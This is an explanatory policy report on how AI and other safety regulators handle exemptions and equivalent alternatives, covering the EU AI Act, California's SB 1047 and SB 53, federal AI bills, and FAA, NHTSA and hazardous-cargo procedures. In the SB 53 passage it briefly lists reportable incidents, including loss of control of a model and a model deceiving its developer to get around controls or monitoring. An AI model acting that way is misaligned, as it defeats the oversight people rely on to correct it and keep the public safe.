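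This is an equivalence showing about method. The company still has to evaluate its model, whatever the Commission decides about the three months of testing. If its argument succeeds, it may evaluate the model differently; otherwise, it has to change its method or face enforcement. A successful argument under Article 52, by contrast, removes the duty to do systemic-risk evaluations.

It is less clear how good the alternative has to be. The Act requires "adequate" means of complying with its own duties, not means equal to the Code's. If the Code goes further than the Act on some point, a non-signatory could in principle do less than a signatory and still comply. In practice, a gap analysis uses the Code as the baseline, and a company has to explain each place where its measures fall short of the Code.

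The Commission warns that non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because its AI Office will understand less about how they comply. That is reasonable when a method is unfamiliar, but it makes an original approach more work than a conventional one, even when the original approach is better. Some companies will probably sign the Code for that reason alone. Enforcement was due to begin only in August 2026, so there has been little time to learn which alternatives the Commission will accept.

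### Federal standards in place of state ones

California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws while the federal government was still deciding whether to have one, and all three prepared for that possibility. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may be able to follow a federal standard instead of the corresponding state requirement.

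A state agency must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state requirement. In California, that agency is the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives incident reports. A developer then files a declaration that it intends to rely on the designated standard. As long as the developer complies with that standard, the state treats it as meeting the state requirement. If the developer breaches the standard, it also violates state law, so the state can still act against it.

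The federal requirements have to be "substantially equivalent to, or more stringent than" the state's. In California and New York, the comparison covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so a federal reporting rule couldn't replace a Californian developer's published safety framework or its transparency reports. Illinois would also accept federal substitutes for its framework duties and independent audits.

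Even for incident reports, equivalence could be hard to judge. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

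A federal rule that required reports of stolen weights within two days would set a much shorter deadline than California's usual fifteen days, but it would not require reports of a model that deceived its developer. An official would have to decide whether the shorter deadline made up for that omission. The word "substantially" leaves some room for that judgement, and Morrison Foerster expects state officials to have broad discretion.

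The three states could also judge the same federal rule differently. If Congress gave developers ten days to report every incident on California's list, the rule would be stricter than California's usual deadline but looser than the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. A developer might then file federal reports for California and keep a separate procedure for the other two states, which is the duplication these provisions are supposed to prevent.

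No state appears to have designated anything yet. On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step and noted that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments to June 2026, describes a voluntary federal scheme under which participating companies give the government access to models before release. The states can designate guidance as well as binding law, so a document's voluntary status may not disqualify it. But early access for government testers is not a duty to report incidents, and it is a poor match for Illinois's audits unless the government also checks whether the company follows its own safety framework.

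Under these provisions, the agency compares the federal text with the state text and the developer files a declaration. Neither step requires evidence about that developer's safety. Careful and careless companies could file the same declaration and get the same treatment until one of them breached the federal standard. The arrangement is therefore closer to a class carve-out than to an individual exemption, although each developer has to opt in. Its purpose is also partly constitutional. Morrison Foerster suggests that it makes courts less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly displaced the state laws.

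The Omnibus gave the European Commission a comparable power over products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission can limit a particular AI Act requirement for the products it specifies if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well. It must make sure that the level of protection doesn't fall. A manufacturer whose product is on the Commission's list benefits without having to show that its own device is safer than a competitor's.

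## What happened to the individual exemption routes proposed for AI in the United States?

Since 2024, American legislators and advocates have drafted at least three individual exemptions for AI developers, and none has become law. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went furthest. For its first four months, the bill would have exempted developers from almost all of its duties if they determined that their model was harmless. An Assembly committee then removed that option, and the governor vetoed the amended bill. An advocacy group proposed a two-page exemption form for specialized AI systems, and in 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations.

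### SB 1047's exemption for harmless models

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as one. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. It could skip all this if it determined that the model would have no "hazardous capability". The bill defined this as the ability to make any of the following much easier:

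- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

The name of the exemption and the standard of proof both changed as the bill went through the legislature.

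| Version (2024) | Name of the exemption | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Positive safety determination | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
| 16 May | Limited duty exemption | The same |
| 5 June | Limited duty exemption | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability |
| 20 June | None | Reasonable assurance that the developer's protocol prevents unreasonable risk |
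| Final version, August | None | Reasonable care to prevent such risk |

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in its text of 5 June, let developers claim the exemption before training by comparing the planned model, which could not yet be tested, with an older one. The developer had to expect the new model to score lower than the older one on all relevant benchmarks and to be no more capable in general. The older model had to either have an exemption already or fall outside the bill's scope and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. A company at the frontier would have had no such model to compare with, so it would have had to train under the full set of duties and claim the exemption afterward if tests found no hazardous capabilities. Companies developing less capable models could then have used the exempted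 model as their comparison.

The comparison was harder to use than it looks because it covered all benchmarks. Models of similar ability usually rank in a different order from one benchmark to the next, so a developer somewhat behind the leader could lose the exemption over a single score. The condition was also carelessly drafted. It referred to benchmarks in the bill's definition of a covered model, but the June amendments had deleted them from that definition. The Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, had until July 2026 to issue guidance on benchmarks.

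General ability is also a poor guide to some dangers. SB 1047 wasn't limited to general-purpose models, so it would have covered the hypothetical biology developer from earlier if its training run was large and expensive enough. A model that only handles DNA and protein sequences would fail every written test, so the comparison would have favoured it even though it could be dangerous in its own field. The developer would also have needed reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability, and a lower score than a chatbot's on a law exam doesn't provide that assurance.

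### Safety margins and later modifications

To claim the exemption, a developer had to be able to give reasonable assurance that its model would not "come close" to a hazardous capability, allowing for a reasonable margin for safety. The bill didn't define this margin. Suppose experts divide an attack on a power grid into twenty steps and agree that a model able to do fifteen of them unaided would be dangerous. A model that can do fourteen isn't hazardous by that measure, but its developer could hardly claim the exemption. A model that can do four would probably qualify. For anything in between, the developer would have to choose a margin and defend it later.

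The bill also required the developer to consider what other people might do to the model, such as training it further, giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, or combining it with other software. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

This made a model's refusals of dangerous requests nearly worthless as evidence. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that someone determined could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) makes a similar point. Leaked figures, which the committee thought might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4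 on 13 trillion word fragments. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 fragments, or about one 65-millionth of the reported GPT-4 training data.

Teaching a model to design pathogens means giving it a new skill, not just changing its behaviour, and should take many more than 100 examples. But the exemption clause didn't state how much further training a developer had to allow for. The June text treated a model as new if someone retrained it with more than 25% of the original computation. That would have been a natural limit, but the exemption clause didn't adopt it.

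The June amendments also tied the definition of a hazardous capability to the exemption. Under the March version, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be much harder to cause without access to any covered model. The June version changed this to access to any non-exempt covered model, which meant treating exempt models as already available to an attacker. The AI blogger thezvi welcomed the change in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, because the old comparison would have become absurd once many companies had covered models. A new model does add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere, but one mistaken exemption would have made every later model look safer too.

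### Wrong claims

Developers decided for themselves whether the exemption applied. A developer had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its claim, but it didn't have to wait for approval.

A developer that made a good-faith mistake before training would still count as complying with the bill if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. This would cover a company whose model turned out stronger than expected in its first tests, but not one that learned of the danger a year after release.

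If a problem was discovered later, the exemption would have been "unreasonable" if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk would have counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the Division, the federal standards institute NIST, or a testing organization cited by the Division or NIST. A developer with an unreasonable exemption would have been treated as having owed all the ordinary duties throughout. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

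These rules seem fairly well designed for an exemption that nobody approves in advance. A developer would have had a reason to read its competitors' safety results, because it could lose the exemption by ignoring a published danger. But competitors don't publish everything, and the bill would have excused a developer that missed a danger nobody else had found either.

### Could anyone have met the standard?

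Opponents claimed that the bill required developers to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would end in catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called virtually impossible. Brookings replied that when the Caltech letter came out, the bill required only reasonable assurance, which its text distinguished from full or practical certainty. This is true of the June text, but the March text gave the critics' claim more support, since it required a developer to rule out that its model might even come close to a hazardous capability. Brookings also concedes that it is quite difficult to find out everything a frontier model can do, which makes it hard to show under either wording that a model lacks an ability.

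The complaint about the perjury clause was weaker. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Under California law, a person commits perjury only by wilfully stating something they know to be false, so an honest but wrong forecast wouldn't be perjury. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, but also reports a more moderate worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company. The legislature eventually replaced perjury with the ordinary civil penalties for lying in documents submitted to the government.

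### Why the Assembly committee removed the exemption

The Assembly privacy committee took up SB 1047 on 18 June 2024 and proposed to abolish the exemption, for two reasons. The first came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber argued that a developer couldn't train a model until it knew whether the model qualified, but had to train the model to find out. The committee quoted this argument and agreed that requiring an assessment of a model before it existed was confusing.

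Under the bill, a developer without an exemption could still train its model once it had the safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and it could claim the exemption after testing. The bill therefore didn't create a catch-22. The Chamber was right that a company at the frontier could seldom have claimed an exemption before training, but it was sensible to require precautions at that stage because nobody yet knew what the model would be able to do.

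The committee's second, more fundamental reason was that the bill was based on the idea that models above the compute threshold are inherently risky, so it made little sense to free some of them from every duty. Yet in the same analysis, the committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless, and that testing them rigorously might be pointless in five years. Its answer was to let the Frontier Model Division change the thresholds by regulation from 2027. This replaced an exemption that each developer could claim with a class carve-out that officials could widen or narrow for everyone.

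Some supporters of the bill regretted the change, arguing that it would probably make compliance much more expensive, especially for companies behind the frontier, without making anyone safer. Those companies could no longer claim an exemption before training. A developer could still argue in its safety protocol that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it would have to write and follow the protocol. Shortly before the committee acted, Thezvi had praised the exemption as an excellent safeguard against covering harmless models by mistake.

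They were probably right about a model that is clearly weaker than several others already in public use. For a model near the frontier, removing the exemption improved safety somewhat, because a developer's own claim could be wrong and the exemption lifted so many duties. Under the June text, the theft of an exempt model's weights didn't count as a safety incident, so the developer wouldn't have had to report it. A narrower exemption, which the committee doesn't appear to have considered, could have lifted the expensive duties while still requiring incident reports and basic security.

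Without the exemption, only the thresholds could keep harmless models out of the bill. The 5 June amendments had already narrowed them by dropping the clause on models with similar performance and adding a requirement that the training computation cost more than $100 million. Thezvi objected that computation keeps getting cheaper, so $100 million would buy more of it over time and increasingly strong models would fall outside the bill.

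Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, didn't bring the exemption back.

### The Center for AI Policy's two-page form

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy and research organization in Washington, published a model federal bill in the spring of 2024. CAIP hoped that congressional offices would use all or part of it (*Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024). The bill was much stricter than SB 1047. It would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into four tiers of concern and issue permits for the riskier ones. A developer of a "high-concern" system would have needed separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the system, hold its weights and deploy it, and would have had to reapply after any substantial change.

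Permit requirements on this scale would cover many systems that pose no catastrophic danger, so CAIP included a fast track. *RTFB*, thezvi's close reading of the bill, describes a form of less than two pages for specialized systems, with no application fee. The bill's examples of such systems were self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, the search for mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

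Thezvi supported easy waivers in principle but thought this list used the wrong test. It sorts systems by intended use, while the danger depends on what a system can do. A weather model takes in atmospheric measurements and can't do much else. But a search engine may run on a general-purpose language model, and a company could train a very capable model, describe it as a search engine and file the short form. He also wondered how the agency would know whether people were using a system only as its developer had claimed. He preferred a waiver for developers whose work cannot create new dangers.

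That would be a low-hazard showing, and nobody could make one for a capable model in two pages. CAIP's list is easier to use, because an official can check a form against it in a few minutes. The fast track was therefore closer to a class carve-out with paperwork than to a judgement about an individual model. Checking a form works for the narrow systems at the start of the list, but the agency would have needed some test of ability for the last two.

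Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the whole bill as an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", in which people need the government's permission before acting. A quick exemption wouldn't resolve that objection, because the developer of a harmless system would still have to file a form.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published a new version of its bill in April 2025. According to *Model Legislation* (2025), the new version still relied on permits, now based on independent private audits. CAIP's list of the bill's main policies doesn't include a fast track, but neither did its list for the 2024 bill, so it is unclear whether the new version kept the exemption.

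### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies apply for relief from existing federal regulations through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which they try out products under relaxed rules for a limited time. Unlike SB 1047 and CAIP's bill, which would have imposed new safety duties and exempted some developers from them, the SANDBOX Act imposes no safety rules for frontier models.

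The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025), a company could seek a waiver to test an AI product, offer it to consumers temporarily, or try out a method of developing AI. According to Lawfare, the waivers could cover almost any federal agency regulation, even one that Congress had ordered the agency to write. They couldn't exempt a company from federal statutes or state laws, or remove consumers' existing rights to sue. A company with an AI system that reads medical scans could therefore seek an exemption from a Food and Drug Administration regulation, but a patient harmed by the system could still sue.

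Under the draft that Nextgov/FCW reviewed, officials would examine whether the product presented risks, including risks to health and safety. An official could find a scan reader's risks acceptable without determining whether the company's alternative would protect people as well as the waived rule does.

The agency responsible for a regulation would have 90 days to act on an application and could extend this once by 30 days, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. If it missed the deadline, the law would treat it as having no objection. Under the EU's Article 52, by contrast, a provider has to comply until the Commission accepts its arguments. A deadline protects applicants from an agency that never replies. But an agency with forty applications and time to study only ten would let the other thirty pass without an objection, and those might include the most complicated products.

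A waiver would last two years. Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* reports that a company could renew it four times, so it could run for ten years if each renewal also lasted two. The company would sign an agreement listing each waived provision. Officials couldn't enforce those provisions against the company as long as it kept to the agreement, according to clauses quoted in the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*.

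In *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, the law firm Steptoe points out a further protection for companies. The only ground the bill expressly gives for revoking a waiver is that the company broke its terms. If a product proved more dangerous than anyone had thought but its maker had kept to the terms, it isn't clear that officials could end the waiver early. Steptoe counts this certainty as an advantage because a company will invest more in an application if it can rely on the result, but it looks like a serious defect for a technology that changes within months.

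If an agency turned a company down, the company could appeal to the director of the White House office and then go to court. Steptoe also expects competitors to sue over valuable waivers. Those lawsuits would give some exemptions more scrutiny than Coglianese and colleagues found to be usual, though competitors would probably complain about lost sales. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, the Center for American Progress attacks the bill as an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

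For now, the bill would do little for a frontier developer worried about catastrophic-risk rules, because those rules are mostly state laws, which the bill cannot waive. That would change if Congress told a federal agency to write such rules. According to Lawfare, a developer could then apply for an exemption from the agency's regulations, but not from any duty in the statute itself.

The SANDBOX Act was still before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*. AI sandbox provisions were also included in the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets. In August 2026, civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove them, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

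### The federal drafts of 2026

This year's main federal proposals contain no known individual exemption, though some of them are long or still vague. The Cato Institute describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of more than 250 pages, as a mixture of transparency duties, limits on state law and support for research, and doesn't name an exemption procedure among its major provisions. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. It is unclear whether a developer could be excused from the tests. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework on 7 October that gives the federal government a role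 in testing. The framework is a set of principles and leaves details such as exemptions for later.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, treats harmless models much as the California committee did. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and AI spending by regulation. The official would have to aim to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, and would have to review the thresholds at least every two years.

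The rulemaking provisions don't let a single developer apply for an exemption. A company with a large but harmless model would have to persuade the official to move the threshold for everyone, including any company of the same size whose model was dangerous. Even if it succeeded, the new threshold couldn't take effect for at least 180 days after the official published the final regulation.

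## How do other safety regulators decide that a different design is equally safe?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois give a developer no way to prove that its own method is as safe as the required one. Older federal safety laws let applicants make that case. An aircraft maker, a car company, a shipper of explosives or a tunnelling contractor can apply to a regulator to use a different design or method, and the applicant always carries the burden of proof. The regulators differ in what they compare the alternative with, and they vary a good deal in how much they tell the public.

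### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of an airliner before an airline can carry passengers in it. It has three procedures for designs that don't fit its rules.

The most routine method is an equivalent-level-of-safety finding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an aircraft manufacturer applying for design approval can leave a requirement unmet if the shortfall is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". For example, American rules called for red exit signs with the word "EXIT", but the FAA has accepted green signs showing a running figure. A manufacturer can test whether passengers find and understand the picture as well as they do the word.

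The manufacturer proposes the compensating features and supplies the data. As part of the ordinary approval, FAA engineers then decide whether the design is equally safe. They don't invite public comment, but the agency publishes a memorandum afterwards. The finding lasts as long as the design approval. If the FAA later discovers that the design is unsafe, it can order operators to modify the aircraft or stop flying it.

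The regulation also requires the FAA to find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe. In the earlier hypothetical, the biology developer's alternative only had to match a rule that did nothing to make its model safer. An aircraft maker in that position would still have to satisfy the FAA that its aircraft was safe.

A manufacturer, airline or pilot with no compensating feature to offer can petition the FAA for an exemption. According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, the petitioner must explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole. The petitioner must also explain either why the exemption would not adversely affect safety or how it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. A petitioner who makes the first safety argument doesn't need to offer a substitute for what the rule requires.

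The FAA's *Petition For Exemption Guide* tells petitioners to file 120 days before they need the exemption. The FAA normally publishes a summary and takes comments, but it can skip this step for good cause, for instance if it has granted identical relief before. A grant states its conditions and usually an end date, and a holder that wants to keep the exemption must petition again before that date. After a refusal, the petitioner has 60 days to request reconsideration. The grounds in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) include a significant new fact and an important factual error by the FAA.

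### Boeing's request for the 737 MAX 7

In late 2023, Boeing petitioned for a temporary exemption for a known defect. The 737 MAX heats its engine inlets to keep ice off them. If pilots left the heat on for more than five minutes in dry air, the inlet could overheat, and pieces could break off and hit the fuselage or a window. Nobody had reported such a failure in service. In August 2023, the FAA had ordered pilots of the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were already carrying passengers, to switch the heat off within five minutes of leaving icing conditions.

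The smaller MAX 7 did not yet have design approval, and FAA rules don't allow the agency to approve a design with a hazard like this. Boeing asked for an exemption until the end of May 2026 so that it could deliver the aircraft while it worked on a permanent fix. Until then, pilots would have followed the same instruction as on the other two models.

A MAX 7 with this flaw could hardly be as safe as one without it. Boeing's case depended on the risk being small enough to accept for a limited time, and on pilots remembering to turn off a switch. With an exemption, the MAX 7 would have been about as safe as the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which had the same defect. That comparison made the request look modest without showing that the MAX 7 would be as safe as the rule required.

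On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The blowout had nothing to do with the engines, but it brought new scrutiny to everything Boeing had requested. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, urged the FAA to refuse the petition, and Boeing withdrew it on 29 January. The FAA never ruled, so we don't know whether it would have accepted Boeing's argument. Withdrawing the petition delayed the MAX 7. Boeing said in July 2025 that work on the fix had pushed the plane's approval into 2026.

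### New standards for one aircraft

When a design is so new or unusual that the rules have no suitable standard for it, the FAA writes special conditions, which are binding requirements for that design alone. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to contain the standards the FAA finds necessary to establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The manufacturer doesn't apply for special conditions and usually wouldn't want them, since they add duties. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment. The manufacturer then has to prove that it meets the conditions, which last as long as the design approval.

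In 2007, the FAA wrote special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries because its existing rules covered older types of battery. Boeing's analysis predicted that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, cells vented smoke on two aircraft within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours. The prediction was based on a wrong assumption about how a battery could fail. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing had redesigned the battery and its housing. Investigators faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

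### Cars

American car makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal standards and can order a recall, but it doesn't approve models before they go on sale. Exemptions are therefore one of the few cases where it judges a design in advance.

Only a manufacturer can apply. The U.S. Code's *General exemptions* section gives it four possible grounds:

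- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle and wouldn't unreasonably lower its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as non-exempt vehicles.

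NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest. Only companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year can get a hardship exemption, which lasts up to three years. An exemption on any other ground lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any twelve months. That cap limits how many people would ride in less safe vehicles if NHTSA granted an exemption by mistake.

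The overall-safety ground lets a manufacturer trade one safety feature against another. A car might brake slightly worse than the standard requires but protect its passengers better in a collision. NHTSA's regulation, *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards* (eCFR), requires the applicant to report failed tests as "comparative performance levels". If the standard allowed 70 metres to stop and the car needed 73, the manufacturer would have to report the 73. It would then describe the car's extra safety features and submit tests showing that the car is safer overall. No formula converts three extra metres of stopping distance into a number of injuries, so NHTSA has to judge whether the better protection makes up for the weaker braking.

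NHTSA publishes each application, takes comments, and gives public reasons for granting or refusing it. It holds no formal hearing, but anyone can request an informal meeting with officials. Every exempted vehicle must have a permanent label listing the standards it doesn't meet. A manufacturer that wants a renewal must apply again in full, though the old exemption continues if the manufacturer files at least 60 days before it expires.

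NHTSA must end or change an exemption if it decides that the exemption no longer serves the public interest, or that the manufacturer obtained it with false or misleading information. This applies even if the manufacturer hasn't broken any of the exemption's terms, and anyone can petition NHTSA to do it. By contrast, the only ground that Senator Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act expressly gives for revoking a waiver is a breach of its terms.

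### Driverless vehicles, 2018 to 2026

Many of the standards are written for cars with human drivers. A self-driving car doesn't need a rear-view mirror or a brake pedal, but a manufacturer can't sell one without them unless NHTSA changes the standard or grants an exemption.

In February 2020, NHTSA granted the first exemption of this kind to Nuro, a Californian start-up. Nuro's R2 was a small electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour and no room for people. The exemption let it omit mirrors, a standard windshield and a rear-view display. Nuro relied on the low-emission ground, so it had to show only that the exemption would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety. That was fairly easy because the R2 carried no people, and one purpose of safety glass is to protect occupants.

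General Motors had a harder case because its vehicles would carry passengers. In 2018 it petitioned for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals, and it withdrew the petition two years later. In 2022 it requested an exemption for the Cruise Origin, a shuttle with no human driver controls, according to Automotive Dive. GM withdrew that petition in 2024, before NHTSA had decided on it, and has since abandoned its robotaxi plans.

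| Vehicle | Applied | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Chevrolet Bolt without controls | January 2018 | Withdrawn, 2020 | Over two years, no decision |
| Nuro R2 | October 2018 | Granted, February 2020 | Over fifteen months |
| GM Cruise Origin | February 2022 | Withdrawn, 2024 | Over two years, no decision |
| Zoox robotaxi | By September 2025 | Granted, July 2026 | Ten months from NHTSA's announcement |

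Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, first tried to do without an exemption. In 2022 it certified that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, already met every federal standard. NHTSA opened an investigation and closed it in August 2025, when it gave Zoox a demonstration exemption. This exemption falls under a separate part of the statute that covers purposes such as research and display. Just Auto reports that Zoox had applied only that June and had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicles met all the standards.

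Demonstration exemptions are quick partly because NHTSA grants them by letter, without the public notice and comment required for a commercial exemption. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported driverless vehicles this way from 2016 to 2025. In April 2025, NHTSA opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States. But a NHTSA letter to Zoox restricted the company from carrying passengers for money, so a commercial robotaxi service still needed the full procedure.

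Zoox also applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA announced the application on 25 September 2025, in *Zoox, Inc.—Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. It then sent Zoox questions, which the company answered in January 2026, and did not request comments on the application's merits until March. The exemption took effect on 31 July 2026 and allows Zoox to build up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, brakes, lamps and crash protection. According to NHTSA (2026), the agency granted it because the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

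### What NHTSA changed

NHTSA announced in June 2025 that it would speed up commercial exemptions, a process that had been "rightly criticized for taking years". It said the delays occurred because applications for driverless vehicles required long exchanges to obtain missing information, and because officials were trying to write one fixed set of conditions for software that would keep changing throughout a vehicle's life.

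NHTSA now publishes guidance on what to include in an application, and it has split its decision into two parts. The exemption contains a lasting condition that the vehicles operate only as NHTSA authorizes. A separate operational authorization sets the initial terms, such as where the vehicles can drive. If the software improves, the manufacturer can request a wider authorization without applying for a new exemption, and NHTSA can tighten the terms if it finds a problem.

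This suits a product that changes every few months, and officials no longer have to foresee what the vehicle will be able to do in five years. It also weakens public scrutiny. The public comments on the application, but the review of that application concentrates on what the vehicle can do now, and the larger and riskier expansions may come later. NHTSA promises in its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* to put each authorization in the public file when it is issued, but by then the agency has already made the decision.

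The two-year limit applies to production, so a vehicle built during that period can stay on the road for the rest of its life under the terms of the exemption. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told reporters that the agency could withdraw Zoox's exemption if it saw major safety issues, according to Aletihad (2026).

On the day of the Zoox grant, NHTSA published an interim rule that allows an exemption to cover vehicles built before the agency grants it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* presents this as better access for innovators. The rule may also make it harder for the agency to refuse an exemption, because a company could apply after building its fleet.

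The comparison is weakest for the driving itself. NHTSA can measure a vehicle's stopping distance or the force a crash puts on a dummy, but it has no federal standard for how well software drives. It began work on one in March 2026 and has announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for it. By law, the standard must be stated in objective terms, with tests that manufacturers can use to check their own vehicles. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Zoox had recently recalled its software over how it handled heavy smoke. None of the eight standards in the exemption would have tested how the software drives in smoke.

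NHTSA is also rewriting standards that assume a human driver, including those on wipers and brakes, and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes. A class carve-out would then let every driverless car omit the gear display, so each company would not have to argue that its own car doesn't need one.

### Hazardous cargo

The rules on transporting hazardous materials set detailed specifications for drums, cylinders, labels and loading. A company that wants to depart from them needs a special permit from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). For example, carbon-fibre cylinders for firefighters' breathing air came into use in the United States under such permits because the specifications had been written for metal cylinders.

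Shippers, carriers and packaging manufacturers can apply, and should do so at least 120 days in advance. eCFR's *Hazardous Materials Program Procedures* requires applicants to cite the exact rule, describe their alternative and estimate how many shipments they will make. Applicants must also report any relevant accidents they know of, identify any added risk and explain how they will deal with it. They must disclose whether the application is connected to an inspection or enforcement action, which would alert officials when a company is seeking permission for something it has already been caught doing.

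The applicant must then prove, with analysis, data or test results, that its alternative is at least as safe as a design that follows the rule. A cylinder maker can do this by bursting, dropping and repeatedly filling both its own cylinders and ones that meet the rule. The regulation also suggests a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way a part could fail, what would happen next and how to prevent the failure.

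Some rules, such as a ban on a shipment or a requirement to fill in a form, don't establish any level of safety. The applicant then has to identify each hazard, each way things could go wrong and the probability of each, and show how it will control the risk. PHMSA must find that the alternative is consistent with the public interest and adequately protects life and property, which is a more open-ended judgement.

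PHMSA also assesses the applicant. It can refuse a permit for a sound cylinder if the company isn't fit to use it safely, and it can consider the company's accident record, past violations and premises. NHTSA's four grounds include no comparable test of a manufacturer's general competence. The fitness test seems an important addition for a product whose safety depends on how the company runs it.

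The agency publishes new applications for comment, but not requests to renew a permit, get an emergency permit or join another company's permit. A company that joins must certify that it understands the permit and must follow the same terms, but it doesn't have to prove again that the packaging is safe. Companies can't join a manufacturing permit, which makes sense because a second factory might make the same cylinder badly.

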